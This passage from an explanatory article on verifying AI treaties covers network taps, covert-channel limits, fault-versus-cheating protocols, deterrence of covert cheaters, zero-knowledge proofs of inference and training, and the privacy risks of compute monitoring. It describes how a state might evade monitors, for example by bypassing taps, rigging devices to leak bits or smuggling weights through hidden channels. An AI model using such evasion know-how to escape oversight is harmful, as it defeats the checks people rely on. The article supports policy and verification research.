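All of this fails if the operator can run a cable that bypasses the tap. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cabling, and everyone who enters and what they touch. Sensors would check for radio and sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals.

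Cankaya considers it realistic to hold hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, though not to eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, a state would need about 35 years to smuggle out a 140-gigabyte model. But the same channel could carry about 1.8 million words a day, so a state might use an approved model for a forbidden purpose and get the answers out. The isolated computers need stricter protection because they include foreign devices that handle the operator's secrets, and leaking even a few bits of those could matter.

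Training is harder to monitor than inference. A few hundred chips can run inference with little outside traffic, so a tap at the edge of the group captures the important data. A large training run may fill a whole data centre, and its most revealing traffic moves between the machines inside. Baker and colleagues note that a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so taps between those machines could store only samples.

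Much of the equipment is also untested in this role. Commercial taps are common, and stock exchanges use them to record trades, but nobody has yet built the FPGA device that would strip hidden messages from the traffic. The design also covers only data centres the verifier knows about.

### Telling a fault from cheating

If the operator cannot produce the data behind a hash, it has failed the check. A result that doesn't match when the job is re-run is more ambiguous. The operator may have lied about the job, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, or the checking software may have a bug.

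If inspectors re-run 3,000 records a day, and one honest record in 100,000 fails to match because of a fault, they will get about 11 false alarms a year. The treaty will soon collapse if the verifier treats each as a violation, but if it dismisses them all, a cheat can explain away a real violation as another fault. Running the check again would expose a fault in the inspectors' computers, but not one in the original run.

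Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are normal, then agreeing on a series of steps that each reveal more until the cause is clear. The working paper does not specify those steps. Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster and finally partial penalties.

The parties also need to limit the number of faults, since a rigged device could cause them on purpose. If the American computer is rigged to give a different output from the others, it blocks the result, and Washington learns one bit about the secret data. A few such faults reveal very little, but thousands could reveal something useful.

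### Why a hidden cheat is easier to deter

Cankaya argues that a system of guards, sensors and imperfect devices is harder for a state to defeat than it may seem, because the state has to do it secretly. An open attacker can fail repeatedly and try again, but a treaty member that wants the others to keep their promises must avoid being caught even once. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary.

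A covert adversary has reason not to cheat if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Repeated cheating is riskier. If each forbidden job has a 2% chance of detection, the chance that at least one is detected rises to 98% over 200 jobs. To avoid detection, the adversary has to make the tap produce false hashes that will still pass a check years later, because switching the tap off would leave hashes obviously missing.

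This argument has limits. A state can practise on copies of the equipment until an attack works reliably. It also stops caring about detection if one secret project would give it a decisive advantage before the others could respond.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In Schnorr's identity test, a simple example, the transcript reveals nothing about the private key, because anyone who picks the challenge in advance can write one that looks just as valid without the key. For AI, the statement would be "I know weights that match this commitment and produce this answer to this prompt."

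These proofs use the fact that checking a calculation can take less work than doing it. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A verifier can check a claimed result with about 50 million, by multiplying both sides of the equation by the same random list of numbers and comparing the results. Proof systems for language models use related tricks and add a way to hide the numbers.

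The prover has to do the extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token, and that those reporting a comparison are roughly 10 to 1,000 times slower than running the model normally. *Sable* (2026) gives figures showing that this overhead is falling fast.

| System | Model | Trillionths of a second per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
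|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| FlashProve | A larger mixture of experts | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

Faster GPUs account for part of the improvement. At these rates, zkLLM would take about 50 minutes to prove a 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion active parameters, and FlashProve would take about one minute. Even FlashProve is still far too slow to prove every answer, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure.

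A verifier could ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers. Using zkLLM's speed on the 13-billion-parameter model, Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could prove about 11,000 answers a day for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the fleet's answers broke the rules. Cankaya estimates that the same audit would take 1,000 GPUs for a model 100 times larger, assuming that the computation needed for each proof grows more slowly than the model. If that computation grew in proportion to the model's size, the audit would take 10,000 GPUs.

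*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work further by proving only some of a model's layers, and reports one test of this on a 70-billion-parameter model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a check that needs much less computation, with commitments that take milliseconds, but it reveals some of the weights to the verifier. Revealing weights may be acceptable between a company and its customer, but much less so between rival states.

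Proving a whole training run is much further off. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) took 131 seconds to prove a 512-token training challenge on a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting the commitment to its weights. A frontier run processes trillions of tokens. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue that this figure applies only to proving everything. Under their proposal, the company commits to intermediate results as it trains, network taps record the traffic between machines, and the company later proves randomly chosen steps. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly for making the GPUs' results exactly repeatable, not including the cost of generating the proofs. They expect a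 proof of concept to take about three years, with 13 open problems to solve first. The design doesn't yet cover mixtures of experts or reinforcement learning, which many leading models use.

The other equipment would still be needed even if proofs took little compute. A proof shows that the committed weights give a certain answer, but not which chips did the work or what else they ran that day. Cankaya therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs as a possible replacement for only the isolated computers, and keeps the taps and the guards.

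### Power and privacy

Equipment that can account for the work of every large data centre could serve purposes other than a treaty's. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing would have "significant potential for abuse". A government might demand signed records from a company it wants to punish, or use the rules to hold back a foreign competitor.

Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve any rule that the chips enforce. Alternatively, the chips could enforce nothing and only sign statements when their owners ask. Owners would then decide whether to share a statement, though a government could still pass a law requiring them to. The treaty and national laws would have to settle who may demand signatures, because the hardware cannot. Baker and colleagues would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months,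 which would leave out most universities and small companies.

Signed logs can reveal a good deal even when they contain only hashes. A new model hash shows that a company has a new model, and the number of records shows how busy its servers are. Chips can reveal less by signing summaries, such as a statement that a training run stayed below a limit. In a location check, a chip can delay its reply so that the timing proves only that it is in a permitted country.

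The harder privacy problem comes from rules about how people use AI. To enforce a ban on covert influence campaigns, one of Cankaya's examples, software has to read a sample of users' prompts and the model's answers. The same software could search for political dissent if it were given a different list of forbidden topics. Cankaya's design can require both governments to sign the software before it runs, so a foreign government could not change the list alone. That does not protect users if both governments want the same search. A treaty could avoid the problem by covering only which models companies train and run, but it would then miss the misuse of approved models.

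Petrie and colleagues argue that determined states can already carry out comprehensive surveillance, so chips that only verify would give them no new coercive power. That conclusion seems hasty, because signed records would make surveillance cheaper and its results harder to dispute.

David Dalrymple's original version of the proposal offered much stronger privacy, because the chips would have checked the rules themselves and reported to nobody, and no authority would have needed to know where they were. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not work this way, because inspectors need a register of owners and locations, and nobody has a reliable way to stop a later update from adding a reporting requirement. A fixed list of always-permitted uses, such as small clusters, would give owners some protection, but the designers could not reliably close a loophole in it.

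Separate devices have an advantage over keys built into the chip. A network tap that only receives a copy of the light cannot shut down an AI chip. A state that leaves the treaty can also unplug the tap, whereas a key inside the chip stays there as long as the chip is in use.
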